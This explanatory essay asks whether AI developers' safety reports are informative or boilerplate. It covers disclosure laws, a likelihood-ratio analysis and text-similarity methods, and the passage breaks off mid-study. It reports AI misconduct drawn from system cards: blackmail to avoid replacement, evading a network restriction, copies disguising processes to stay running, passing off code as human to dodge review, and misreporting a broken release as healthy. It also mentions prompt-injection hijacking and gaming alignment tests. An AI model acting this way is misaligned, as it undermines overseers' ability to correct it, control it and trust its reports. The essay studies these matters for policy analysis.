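# Are AI Developers' Safety Reports Informative or Becoming Boilerplate?

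## What AI developers publish about safety, and what would make it informative

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish documents about the dangers of those models and the steps they take to contain them. They began doing so voluntarily, but California has required some of these documents since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar act, and the European Union has its own rules. The readers include regulators, journalists, researchers, corporate customers and other AI companies. Most of these readers have little other information, because they cannot test a model before its release or inspect its safeguards from the inside.

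How much readers learn is less clear. A company may report a test result that it could not have reported if its model had been more dangerous. It may also write boilerplate, which is text so general that it would fit almost any developer, model or year. Both can be true, and they often appear on the same page.

### Four kinds of document

"Safety disclosure" here means any of four kinds of document that a developer's own staff write. Outside evaluators, which are organizations independent of the developer that test its models or review its safety claims, sometimes contribute.

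The shortest safety document is usually the model card, which describes one AI model: its intended uses, test results and known limits. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, is an example. With a major model release, a developer publishes a longer document called a system card. It covers capability tests, safety tests and safeguards, including the filters and monitoring around the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, is about 120 pages long.

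Cards cover a particular release, while a safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. For each, it defines a "High" level of capability, at which it promises safeguards before release, and a "Critical" level, at which it promises them during development too. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

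METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows what safety frameworks usually contain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted it for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the European rules and secondarily on California's law and on features that existing frameworks share. Its headings cover monitoring after release, outside assessors, the reports that the developer will write on each model, and who is responsible for risk inside the company. The template is useful, but it also shows that a competent author can write much of a framework without knowing anything about the company.

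The fourth document is the risk report, a developer's periodic account of the risks its models pose and how it manages them. Anthropic released an early one in October 2025, a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work or escape its control. The company argued that this risk was very low but not negligible, and METR reviewed the argument. The main differences from a system card are that a risk report need not wait for a launch and can cover everything a company is running, including models that only its employees use.

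### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card. This was a short record to accompany every trained model, with nine sections, from the model's basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. They worried mainly that a good average score can hide bad performance for particular groups of people. The main part of the card was therefore a set of test results that the developer would break down by, for instance, age, gender or skin type. The paper gives two examples, one for a detector of smiles in photographs and one for a program that scores comments for toxicity.

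A card like that is informative because its numbers depend on how well the model works. The developer of a smile detector that fails on older faces cannot honestly report the same numbers as the developer of one that works on everybody. Later cards for general-purpose models have partly lost this advantage, because these models have no single task whose error rate would show whether they are safe, and nobody has yet seen them do the worst things they might do.

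OpenAI used the name "system card" for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and again for GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card was about 60 pages long and described how outside experts had probed the model for help with weapons, fraud and other harms, and how OpenAI had then changed it. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish one at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Because of these frameworks, a system card also had to record whether the new model had reached one of the thresholds in its developer's framework, and so whether stricter safeguards applied.

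Anthropic's card of May 2025, for example, opens with the training data, the training process and the decision to release, including the level of protection the company chose for each model. A chapter on safeguards gives the rates at which the models refused harmful requests and wrongly refused harmless ones, with further tests on child safety, bias and attempts to get the model to break its rules. The next chapter covers agents (models that operate a computer or write and run code) and reports how often hidden instructions on a web page could hijack them. An alignment assessment then looks for deception, hidden goals and attempts at self-preservation. Shorter chapters discuss the possible welfare of the model and "reward hacking", where a model passes a coding test by a trick without solving the problem. The last chapter reports the tests the company's framework requires, on biological and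 other weapons, autonomous research and cyberattacks.

These chapters vary greatly in how informative they are. The account of the training data is a few general sentences that would fit most rivals' models. The weapons tests, however, led Anthropic to a conclusion it had commercial reasons to avoid. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections, and it released the model with them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

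### What the law requires developers to publish

Of the three American state laws, only California's is in force. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It calls every developer of such a model a "frontier developer", and a "large" one if its corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The legislators noted that the main developers already published frameworks as good practice, but found that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

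A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of third parties, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks from models that it uses only internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The act does not define "material", so the developer initially decides which changes need explaining.

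The other main duty falls at the moment of release. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" with seven items:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to get in touch
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- general restrictions on its use

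Hardly any of this concerns danger. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and whatever else it did to follow its framework. A system card or model card that includes the required items satisfies the duty. A company below the revenue threshold can therefore comply fully with a document that contains almost no information about risk. For a company above the threshold, how informative the document is depends on how much the company puts into its summaries. The act gives no instruction on this beyond encouraging developers to match industry best practice.

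"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Much of a system card, such as results on bias, falls outside this definition and remains voluntary.

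Developers may redact what they publish where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction permits, and keep the full text for five years. So a reader should at least learn that something is missing. Other material never reaches the public at all. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months, and the act exempts these summaries from public-records requests. (It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties.)

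New York's law follows the same plan as California's, and long stretches of it are identical. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company that publishes a single framework for both states would have to meet the stricter New York wording. How much detail is enough will depend on the new office in the Department of Financial Services that is to implement the act.

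In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to enact such a law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes its requirement for an annual independent audit as a significant step beyond the earlier laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets access to the unredacted versions of everything a large developer publishes under the act. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor certifies compliance with the act, not the safety of the models, although compliance includes following one's own framework and not misleading the public about it. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable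 format "to facilitate verification of model claims".

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which compares the three laws, gives January 1, 2027, as the start date of the Illinois act, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The clause on transparency reports has no separate later date.

The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models, and a provider may show that it meets them by signing a code of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the obligations took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers a year later. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and their vice-chairs,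 is far more demanding about content than any of the state laws. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. For each model, they must write a "Model Report" that includes all evaluation results relevant to its systemic risks, how they ran and scored each test, comparisons with human performance where applicable, the limitations of their safeguards, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Every update to the framework or a Model Report, material or not, needs a changelog describing how and why the text changed.

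Developers send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, the unredacted framework and the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. They publish summarized versions of these documents only "as necessary".

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
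| Safety framework | Public | Public, "in detail" | Public | Full text to the AI Office; public summary "as necessary" |
| Report on each new model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release; risk summaries machine-readable | Full text to the AI Office, normally by release; public summary "as necessary" |
| Change of framework | Justification within 30 days if material | Justification within 30 days if material | Justification within 30 days if material | Changelog for every update |
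| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, with redacted report public | No general duty to publish one |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. It lists the proper level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. If the purpose is evidence, a disclosure should meet the standard that applies to evidence generally.

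### The likelihood ratio

A statement is informative if it should change a reader's estimate of the risk, because a safer and a less safe developer would not be equally likely to make it. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability that a developer would make the statement if its model were dangerous, divided by the probability that it would make the same statement if the model were not. Bayes' rule then tells the reader how far to move:

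odds of danger after reading = odds of danger before reading × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more the statement should reassure the reader, and a ratio above 1 should worry them.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. In the system card, the company writes that it takes safety seriously and tests its models thoroughly. If 95% of developers with dangerous models would write that, and 98% of other developers would, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, and the reader's estimate drops from 10% to 9.7%. Suppose the company also reports that an outside evaluator spent two weeks trying to get working instructions for a weapon out of the model and failed. If 20% of developers with dangerous models could report this, and 80% of other developers could, the ratio is 0.25. Starting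 again from 10%, the estimate falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7%.

The percentages are only illustrative, but the arithmetic shows more generally that what a card omits is also evidence. On the same figures, a reader who finds no such result in the card should raise the estimate from 10% to about 31%, since 80% of the dangerous cases and only 20% of the safe ones would leave it out. Omitting even a platitude, the sentence about taking safety seriously, would raise the estimate from 10% to about 22%. Every developer therefore has a reason to include that sentence, although it gains almost nothing by doing so.

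The 20% combines several kinds of failure. The evaluator may have missed the danger, the developer may have misreported the outcome, or the model may have behaved well because it recognized a test. Bengio and colleagues found that this last problem has become more common and that it could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release. If it raises the share of dangerous models that pass from 20% to 60%, the same sentence about two weeks of testing lowers the estimate only to 7.7%. Comparing the reports' wording from year to year would not reveal this change.

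Legal duties also affect how informative safety reports are. Once every developer must state that it has a process for reviewing its safeguards, the statement's presence no longer helps readers tell developers apart, and only its content can. A duty to publish results has a different effect because developers can no longer choose to withhold bad ones. SB 53 includes both kinds of duty.

Unfavorable results in a safety report are harder to evaluate than favorable ones. In its May 2025 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs of a fictional scenario that left it few other ways to avoid being replaced. The result is worrying, but it is also a sign that Anthropic looked for such behavior and was willing to publish what it found. A rival whose card has no such figure may not have run the test. A reader comparing the two cards has to consider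 how likely each company was to run the test, find the behavior and publish the result, and the figure is only partial evidence of this.

### Four properties that "informative" runs together

People who call a safety disclosure informative may mean that it is new, that it is specific, that somebody can check it, or that somebody uses it. Disclosures have some of these qualities but not others often enough to cause confusion.

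Whether something is new depends on what the reader already knew. A fact repeated from last year's card has a likelihood ratio of 1 for anyone who read that card, meaning it gives them no new evidence. But repeated wording can convey new information. If a developer writes that it found no sign of a certain dangerous capability, and repeats the sentence verbatim a year later about a much stronger model, the second report gives readers considerable new information. A newly written introduction about the company's commitment to safety gives them little.

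Specificity is the extent to which a text names particular quantities, tests, dates, people and events. It helps make a report informative because fewer developers can truthfully make a specific statement than a vague one. But a specific statement can still be uninformative about safety. A company can state exactly how many hours its testers worked, and the number may be the same whether or not the model is dangerous.

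A claim is more informative if outsiders can check it, because a developer with something to hide is less likely to risk making it. Most vague claims cannot be checked, since no evidence would show them to be false, but many specific claims cannot be checked either. For example, the public cannot verify a score of 12% on a private test that no outsider has seen. Some readers can also check more than others. An Illinois auditor will be able to compare a redacted passage with the original, and the AI Office can ask a signatory for more samples from an evaluation, but a journalist can do neither.

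Whether a statement is informative is separate from whether anyone uses it. The definition above concerns how an estimate should change, so a statement can meet it and still go unread on a company's website. People can also act on text that shouldn't change their estimate, as when a customer ticks a box because a system card exists. Disclosure can also affect the developer's own staff. If engineers fix a safeguard because they know they will have to write down a test result before launch, the disclosure has had an effect before anyone else has seen it.

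## Three answers, and the points on which they part

People who read safety reports closely disagree about their value, and their answers fall roughly into three groups. Some think the reports are informative, because developers publish far more than they have to, including results that make them look bad. Others hold the ritual view, that disclosure is becoming a ceremony that reassures people without telling them much. Those who hold the evidence-gap view accept that the reports are detailed and often candid, but don't think they settle how dangerous a model is, because the evidence that would settle it is hidden from readers or does not exist. A reader might well hold different views about different chapters of the same report.

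### The case that the documents inform

The best example for this side is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same model, but Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos lacks those safeguards and goes only to vetted partners. A company that only wanted to reassure its customers would have left out much of this card. When Anthropic tested the model without extra safeguards, instructions hidden in web pages hijacked it in 29.7% of attempts, compared with 5.9% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. (With updated safeguards that the company planned to deploy, the rate was zero.) During use inside the company, the model got around a network restriction after writing in its reasoning that this might count as evading security controls. In another case, several copies of the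 model that had accidentally started work in the same directory shut down each other's processes, launched decoys and disguised the names of new processes to keep them running.

OpenAI has made similar admissions. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports, in the first of six opening points, that the new models are more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though they still do so rarely. On a test of whether a model can work without overwriting a user's data, the flagship model scored 0.83, down from its predecessor's 0.88.

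California's law requires a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, and most of these figures go well beyond that. A developer is more believable when it publishes a result it had reason to omit and no duty to disclose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the company's aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety. If customers and regulators reward candor, a developer gains from an honest card even when its contents are unflattering.

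Not every embarrassing passage deserves this credit, however. The Fable card describes five occasions on which the model failed Anthropic's staff. In one, it tried to pass off its code as a human's so that the change would need one approval instead of two. In another, it told an engineer that a software release was healthy while tens of thousands of errors accumulated under names it had not searched for. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's framework concerns models that could replace its research staff, and the company cites these failures as a significant reason for concluding that this model could not. Anthropic therefore had a motive to publish them that it did not have for the figures on hijacking, which are better evidence of candor.

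Readers also cannot tell what a company has left out. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's concession about Anthropic's own reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, concludes that a document's page count and its completeness are separate measurements.

In July 2026 two AI researchers, David Rein and Andy Jones, discussed the page counts of safety reports. Jones gave 319 pages for Anthropic's Fable, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. (The full GPT-5.6 card runs to about 80, so the 77 probably came from the version OpenAI issued with a limited preview.) The counts do support one part of the case, since a developer can evidently release a leading model with a 26-page report and Anthropic wrote about twelve times as much.

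The tables of contents show where the extra pages went. Anthropic spends 54 pages on the tests its framework requires and on cyberattacks, and OpenAI spends just under 50 on roughly the same topics. The chapters on whether the model deceives, hides its goals or oversteps its instructions differ most, with 119 pages in Anthropic's card and about 17 in OpenAI's. About a hundred more of Anthropic's pages cover general capability scores, the model's possible welfare and an appendix, and have little to do with danger. Even where two cards cover the same subject, the results may not be comparable. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that companies often run different tests, or the same test with different versions, tools and settings.

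None of this shows whether disclosure is getting better or worse. The three counts compare companies at about the same time, while the claim about ritual concerns how each company's documents change over the years. The ranking would be the same if Anthropic had cut its cards from 400 pages to 319 while Google's had grown from 10 to 26, or if both had moved the other way. Finding a trend requires comparing successive documents from the same developer. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 was about 120 pages in May 2025, so its cards have more than doubled in length in about a year. The company is therefore not writing less, though longer cards can still be repetitive.

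### The case that disclosure is becoming ritual

Sociologists and accounting scholars have long asked why organizations keep up procedures that seem to achieve little. John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave an influential answer in a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*. Laws, professions and public opinion lead people to expect certain structures in any proper organization, such as a personnel department or a planning office. An organization that adopts them gains legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not they improve the work. But following them strictly often interferes with the work, so the organization keeps the structures for show while its staff carry on much as before. Meyer and Rowan called this separation "decoupling". Outsiders help maintain it by trusting the structures without inspecting them too closely. Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie, and the people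 who run the planning office may sincerely believe in it.

Under a decoupled safety framework, a developer would have thresholds, a responsible officer and a yearly review, but would base release dates on commercial considerations. From outside, this would look exactly like a working framework until a threshold conflicted with a launch, so such conflicts are the most useful cases to study. Anthropic's decision to put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 is some evidence against decoupling, but it is not conclusive because the model was still released.

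In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, described how auditing had spread through British hospitals, universities and public services. Auditors cannot inspect everything, so they came to examine each organization's own systems of control. Organizations responded by building systems that left a trail for auditors to follow. An auditor could then certify that the trail was in order, but it was hard to tell what this showed about the teaching or the medical care. Power saw two ways for an audit to fail. The organization may keep the audit separate from its real work so that it changes nothing, as in decoupling, or staff may shift their effort to whatever auditors can examine.

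The length of a 300-page card is a symptom of the second kind of failure if a safety team spends weeks filling in its tables when it could be improving safeguards. Power's argument also applies to the Illinois audit, which certifies compliance rather than safety.

One of Anthropic's checks could count as either a safeguard or a ceremony. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview a draft of the Fable card's alignment chapter, along with access to many internal staff discussions, and asked it for a publishable opinion. The model judged the chapter fair. Anthropic printed the opinion and remarked that its tone was slightly warmer than the model's own list of concerns seemed to merit. The opinion does have content, including a warning that the chapter does not recount every problem that staff found and fixed during development, even though a company's product vouching for the company's report sounds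 like a ritual.

Outside evaluators face a similar charge. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center which some of those employees share. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to step aside. This is a serious objection to treating METR's approval as a guarantee, but it has less force against evidence that METR publishes, because other people can examine that evidence.

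A harsher accusation is "safetywashing", a word modeled on "greenwashing". It ordinarily means presenting a company or product as safer than it is. Richard Ren and colleagues used it more narrowly in *Safetywashing* (2024), to mean passing off gains in general capability as gains in safety. They combined many models' scores on ordinary capability tests into one measure, then checked how closely scores on safety tests followed it. Many followed it closely, so a table of rising safety scores may show only that the new model is more capable. The 2026 cards don't fit this pattern well, because some of their safety scores fell as capability rose. For example, Mythos 5 refused 90% of malicious requests in a coding test, while the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95%.

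Direct evidence of ritual in AI documents is easiest to find outside the leading developers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can run. All but two models had a card, and about three-quarters had fields specifically about safety. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, and didn't describe the tests or the failures the developer had seen. The wording depended mainly on which company had written it, and how often a model was downloaded was almost unrelated to how fully its card covered governance. That is what one would expect if developers wrote from habit and readers made no demands. However, the study relied on keyword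 counts, a crude measure of content, and most of these developers publish nothing like a 300-page card.

Leading developers write stock sentences too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and its card for GPT-5.6 begin their sections on training data with the same words. OpenAI also uses boilerplate to describe its safeguards, which are its "strongest set of safeguards to date" in the earlier card and "our most robust yet" in the later one. It is harder to tell how far such language extends into the passages about danger. In *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, Samadi (2026) thinks the best cards let a reader follow how a test result became a risk rating, while the weaker ones make safety language "too fluent", so that it sounds more confident than the evidence justifies.

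### The case that the evidence is missing

A card can be new, specific and candid and still not let readers judge the risk for themselves, as the Fable card's treatment of automated AI research shows. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI brings about a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The company concluded that neither condition was met. Its main reason on the first was that its staff had used the model extensively and did not find it close to replacing them. On the second, it cited unpublished internal measures that showed no sustained doubling of the pace of its progress due to AI. It also relied on a capability index that showed steady improvement but no further acceleration. The card includes results from automated tests of research tasks, but recent models have beaten the best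 human scores on many of these, and Anthropic no longer relies on them. The card reports these results in detail but gives only a sentence or so to the unpublished measures that helped the company reach its conclusion.

The same card at first described the risk from misalignment as "low" in its summary but "very low" in the chapter being summarized. Sixteen days after publication, Anthropic changed the summary to "very low". An outsider probably could not have worked out from the published results which of the two was right.

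Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company withholds material. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. The company's answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the problem goes deeper than secrecy. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, though she published the essay in her own name. It concerns the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and the argument goes like this:

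1. Companies can and should manage their own safety. But to bring this risk down to an acceptable level and keep it there, the world will probably need shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and across borders.
2. Nobody can work out such standards without a shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it, and how well that works.
3. The companies' public claims do not provide this understanding. They are too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute cleanly, and no company's claims cover all the important questions.
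4. The science is also immature. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to game the test.
5. So the most urgent need is for far more and better evidence, from companies and from outside investigators, and not for verification of the claims that companies make now.
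6. Whoever produces the evidence should publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions without relying on an evaluator's judgment.

Cotra gives three reasons for the last step. Rival companies learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents, because social and legal obstacles make it hard to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry have different incentives, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from going fast. And if evaluators must show their evidence and methods, readers can tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. This partly answers Gyges, whose objections apply most strongly to an evaluator that people must take on trust.

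The fourth premise matters most for system cards, because hidden evidence and missing evidence need different remedies. If Anthropic has good measures of how much AI speeds up its research, an evaluator with access can look at them and report back. Access would help much less with the biology chapter of the Fable card, because even an auditor who saw everything would share Anthropic's uncertainty about whether the model could substantially help people create new kinds of biological weapons. In one exercise, teams of general biologists using the model outperformed teams of specialists, and expert graders estimated that two days of the teams' work was worth 40 to 95 working days. But the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers found truly new, and the company could not test whether its biological designs would work. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the threshold, but called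 this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models.

The fifth premise is open to challenge because some of what companies promise is already precise enough to verify, such as whether they ran the tests their frameworks require. A finding that one of them had not would be important. Cotra calls auditing and verification valuable, so the disagreement is mainly over what should come first. The sixth premise runs into practical limits. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Evaluators also depend on the companies' consent. Under current norms, they have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to make public, as Cotra complained in an earlier essay, *Total research transparency would be nice*.

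### Four disputed questions

Much of the disagreement is about whether the text changes when the facts do. If the documents are informative, the relevant passages should change when a developer trains a much stronger model, suffers an incident or replaces a safeguard, and stay fairly stable otherwise. The ritual view would gain support, and the informative view would lose it, if the wording stayed the same through large changes in the facts, if it changed when the facts had not, or if developers altered their commitments without saying so. Researchers have begun to check for such unannounced alterations. Readers can test the evidence-gap view by comparing the final risk rating with the published test results. If the results vary a great deal from card to card and the rating stays at "very low", something that readers cannot see is probably keeping it there. If outsiders can predict the rating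 from the results, the gap is small.

The views also differ on whether the claims are specific and checkable. If outsiders can test the claims about danger, and those claims mostly hold up, that would support the informative view and weaken the ritual one. If the specific details are mostly about harmless matters and the statements about danger are vague, that would do the reverse. The evidence-gap view could be tested by giving one group of experts only the published documents and another group full access, then asking both to rate the risk. Close agreement within and between the groups would suggest that the unpublished evidence adds little. If the experts with full access disagreed with each other as much as those without it, the main problem would be that the evidence doesn't exist, as Cotra argues, rather than that developers withhold it.

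The three answers also differ on whether anyone acts on the documents. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask what companies should publish, for whom, and which decisions it might inform. The informative view needs examples such as a customer who chooses another model, a regulator who opens an inquiry, or a developer who delays a launch because of a result it will have to publish. The ritual view is stronger if people respond only to the existence of a card, or don't respond at all. But some people do read the cards closely, which counts against the strongest form of that view. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies study their rivals' cards to learn how they handle training and monitoring, but find too little practical detail. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reviews a later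 Anthropic card of more than 200 pages. Because the cards now come so often, the post concentrates on what has changed. The evidence-gap view would be stronger if readers used individual test results but looked elsewhere to judge the overall risk, and weaker if regulators or insurers found the published ratings good enough to act on.

Liability is the remaining point of dispute. California's penalties for misleading statements about catastrophic risk should deter false reassurances, which would make true ones more believable. It would support the informative view if developers responded with more precise claims and franker admissions, and the ritual view if their lawyers replaced claims with caveats that could never be false. On the evidence-gap view, the law should make little difference to the central judgment, because nobody could prove that a rating of "very low" was wrong. A successful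 case against a developer over such a rating would count against that view. Researchers can compare cards from before and after the California law took effect, although the models also grew more capable over that period.

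## How researchers detect repeated text in company reports

AI developers have published system cards for only a few years, which is little time to see whether the wording responds to events. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have a much longer record. Each files an annual report, the 10-K, and three shorter quarterly reports, the 10-Qs, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets. The main headings are the same for every company, and filings since the mid-1990s are online, so accounting and finance researchers can compare hundreds of thousands of reports with the same company's earlier ones and check what happened to the company afterwards. Their findings can suggest what to look for in AI documents but may not hold for them.

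### From two reports to one number

The usual procedure is simple enough to do by hand on a short text:

1. Pair each report with its predecessor. An annual report goes with the previous year's, and a quarterly report with the one for the same quarter a year earlier, because many businesses are seasonal.
2. Strip out formatting and tables, and split the rest into sections, so that this year's account of legal disputes sits beside last year's.
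3. List every word that appears in either version of a section, and count how often each version uses it. This discards the order of the words.
4. Calculate from the counts how similar the two versions are.

Cleaning the text can remove important information. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, removed tables if more than 15% of their characters were numeric. That is sensible in a study of prose, but the same rule would remove most of a system card's test results, which are the part most likely to change with the model. AI documents are also harder to split into sections. Even with the SEC's fixed headings, Cohen and his co-authors had to run their search many times to catch inconsistent labels, and system cards have no fixed headings.

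There are several ways to do the last step. Jaccard similarity counts each distinct word once, however often it occurs:

Jaccard = (number of distinct words in both texts) / (number of distinct words in either text)

Cosine similarity also takes account of how often each word occurs. If the old text uses word *i* a total of *aᵢ* times and the new text uses it *bᵢ* times, then

cosine = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²)

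Both measures are 0 for texts with no words in common and 1 for identical texts. Edit distance here is the smallest number of words that must be added or deleted to turn one text into the other. Unlike the other two, it depends on word order.

If one year's system card says "We tested the model for cyber risk and found no critical capability" and the next year's says "We tested the model for cyber risk and found high capability", the two sentences share 10 words. The old sentence has 12 words and the new one has 11, with no repeats in either, so there are 13 distinct words in total. The Jaccard similarity is therefore 10/13, or 0.77, and the cosine similarity is 10/(√12 × √11), or 0.87. The edit distance, counting only additions and deletions, is three, because "no" and "critical" are deleted and "high" is added. The sentence has hardly changed by any of these measures, even though its conclusion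 has changed from a reassurance to a warning.

The scores can also be low when the conclusion hasn't changed. If the new card had read "Our staff evaluated this system's cyber abilities and saw nothing critical", the Jaccard similarity would drop to 0.15 and the cosine to 0.26. And because the counts ignore word order, "the new model is safer than the old model" and "the old model is safer than the new model" get a perfect score of 1 on both measures.

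Researchers adjust the counts to reduce some of these problems. *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications* (Brown and Tucker, 2011) brought cosine similarity into accounting research and gave less weight to very common words, so that a shared "the" counted for little. Other researchers delete such words. This can hide important differences between safety documents, because many standard lists of words to delete include "no" and "not". Deleting "no" makes "found no critical capability" identical to "found critical capability".

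Researchers also need to adjust for document length. A long document is more likely than a short one to contain any given word, so two long documents tend to look alike. Brown and Tucker estimated how much similarity to expect from length alone and analyzed only the remainder. Comparing successive system cards of very different lengths would require a similar adjustment.

A similarity score also means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it. On the same company filings, Cohen and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.87 using cosine, 0.39 using Jaccard, and 0.15 using a measure based on a word processor's "Track Changes" function. A score of 0.6 would be below average for cosine but above average for Jaccard. The correlation between the cosine and Track Changes scores was only 0.21, so the two measures often gave different rankings of which reports had changed most.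 In a survey of the field, Loughran and McDonald (2016) call textual analysis "substantially less precise" than the quantitative methods that accounting researchers traditionally use.

### Whether reports change when companies do

Brown and Tucker studied Management's Discussion and Analysis, the part of the 10-K in which executives explain the year's results. The SEC had worried that companies were repeating themselves there. The researchers reasoned that repetition is a problem only if the business has changed, so they compared how much each company's discussion had changed with how much its business had. The same test on AI documents would need a measure of how much the facts have changed that is independent of the text.

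From 1997 to 2006, companies with larger economic changes rewrote the discussion more, which is evidence that it was not just a formality. Share prices also moved more when a company filed a report with a heavily revised discussion, but analysts did not change their earnings forecasts any more than usual. Over time, the discussions grew longer but changed less from year to year, and the price reaction to changes weakened. Brown and Tucker took this as a sign that the discussions were becoming less useful to investors.

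*Lazy Prices* disputes that last inference. Its sample is much larger, with about 87,000 annual and 258,000 quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014. Each month the researchers ranked companies by how similar their latest report was to the one a year earlier. They calculated the profit an investor would have made by buying shares in the fifth of companies whose reports had changed least and betting against the fifth whose reports had changed most. Each position was held for three months, starting in the month after the company filed.

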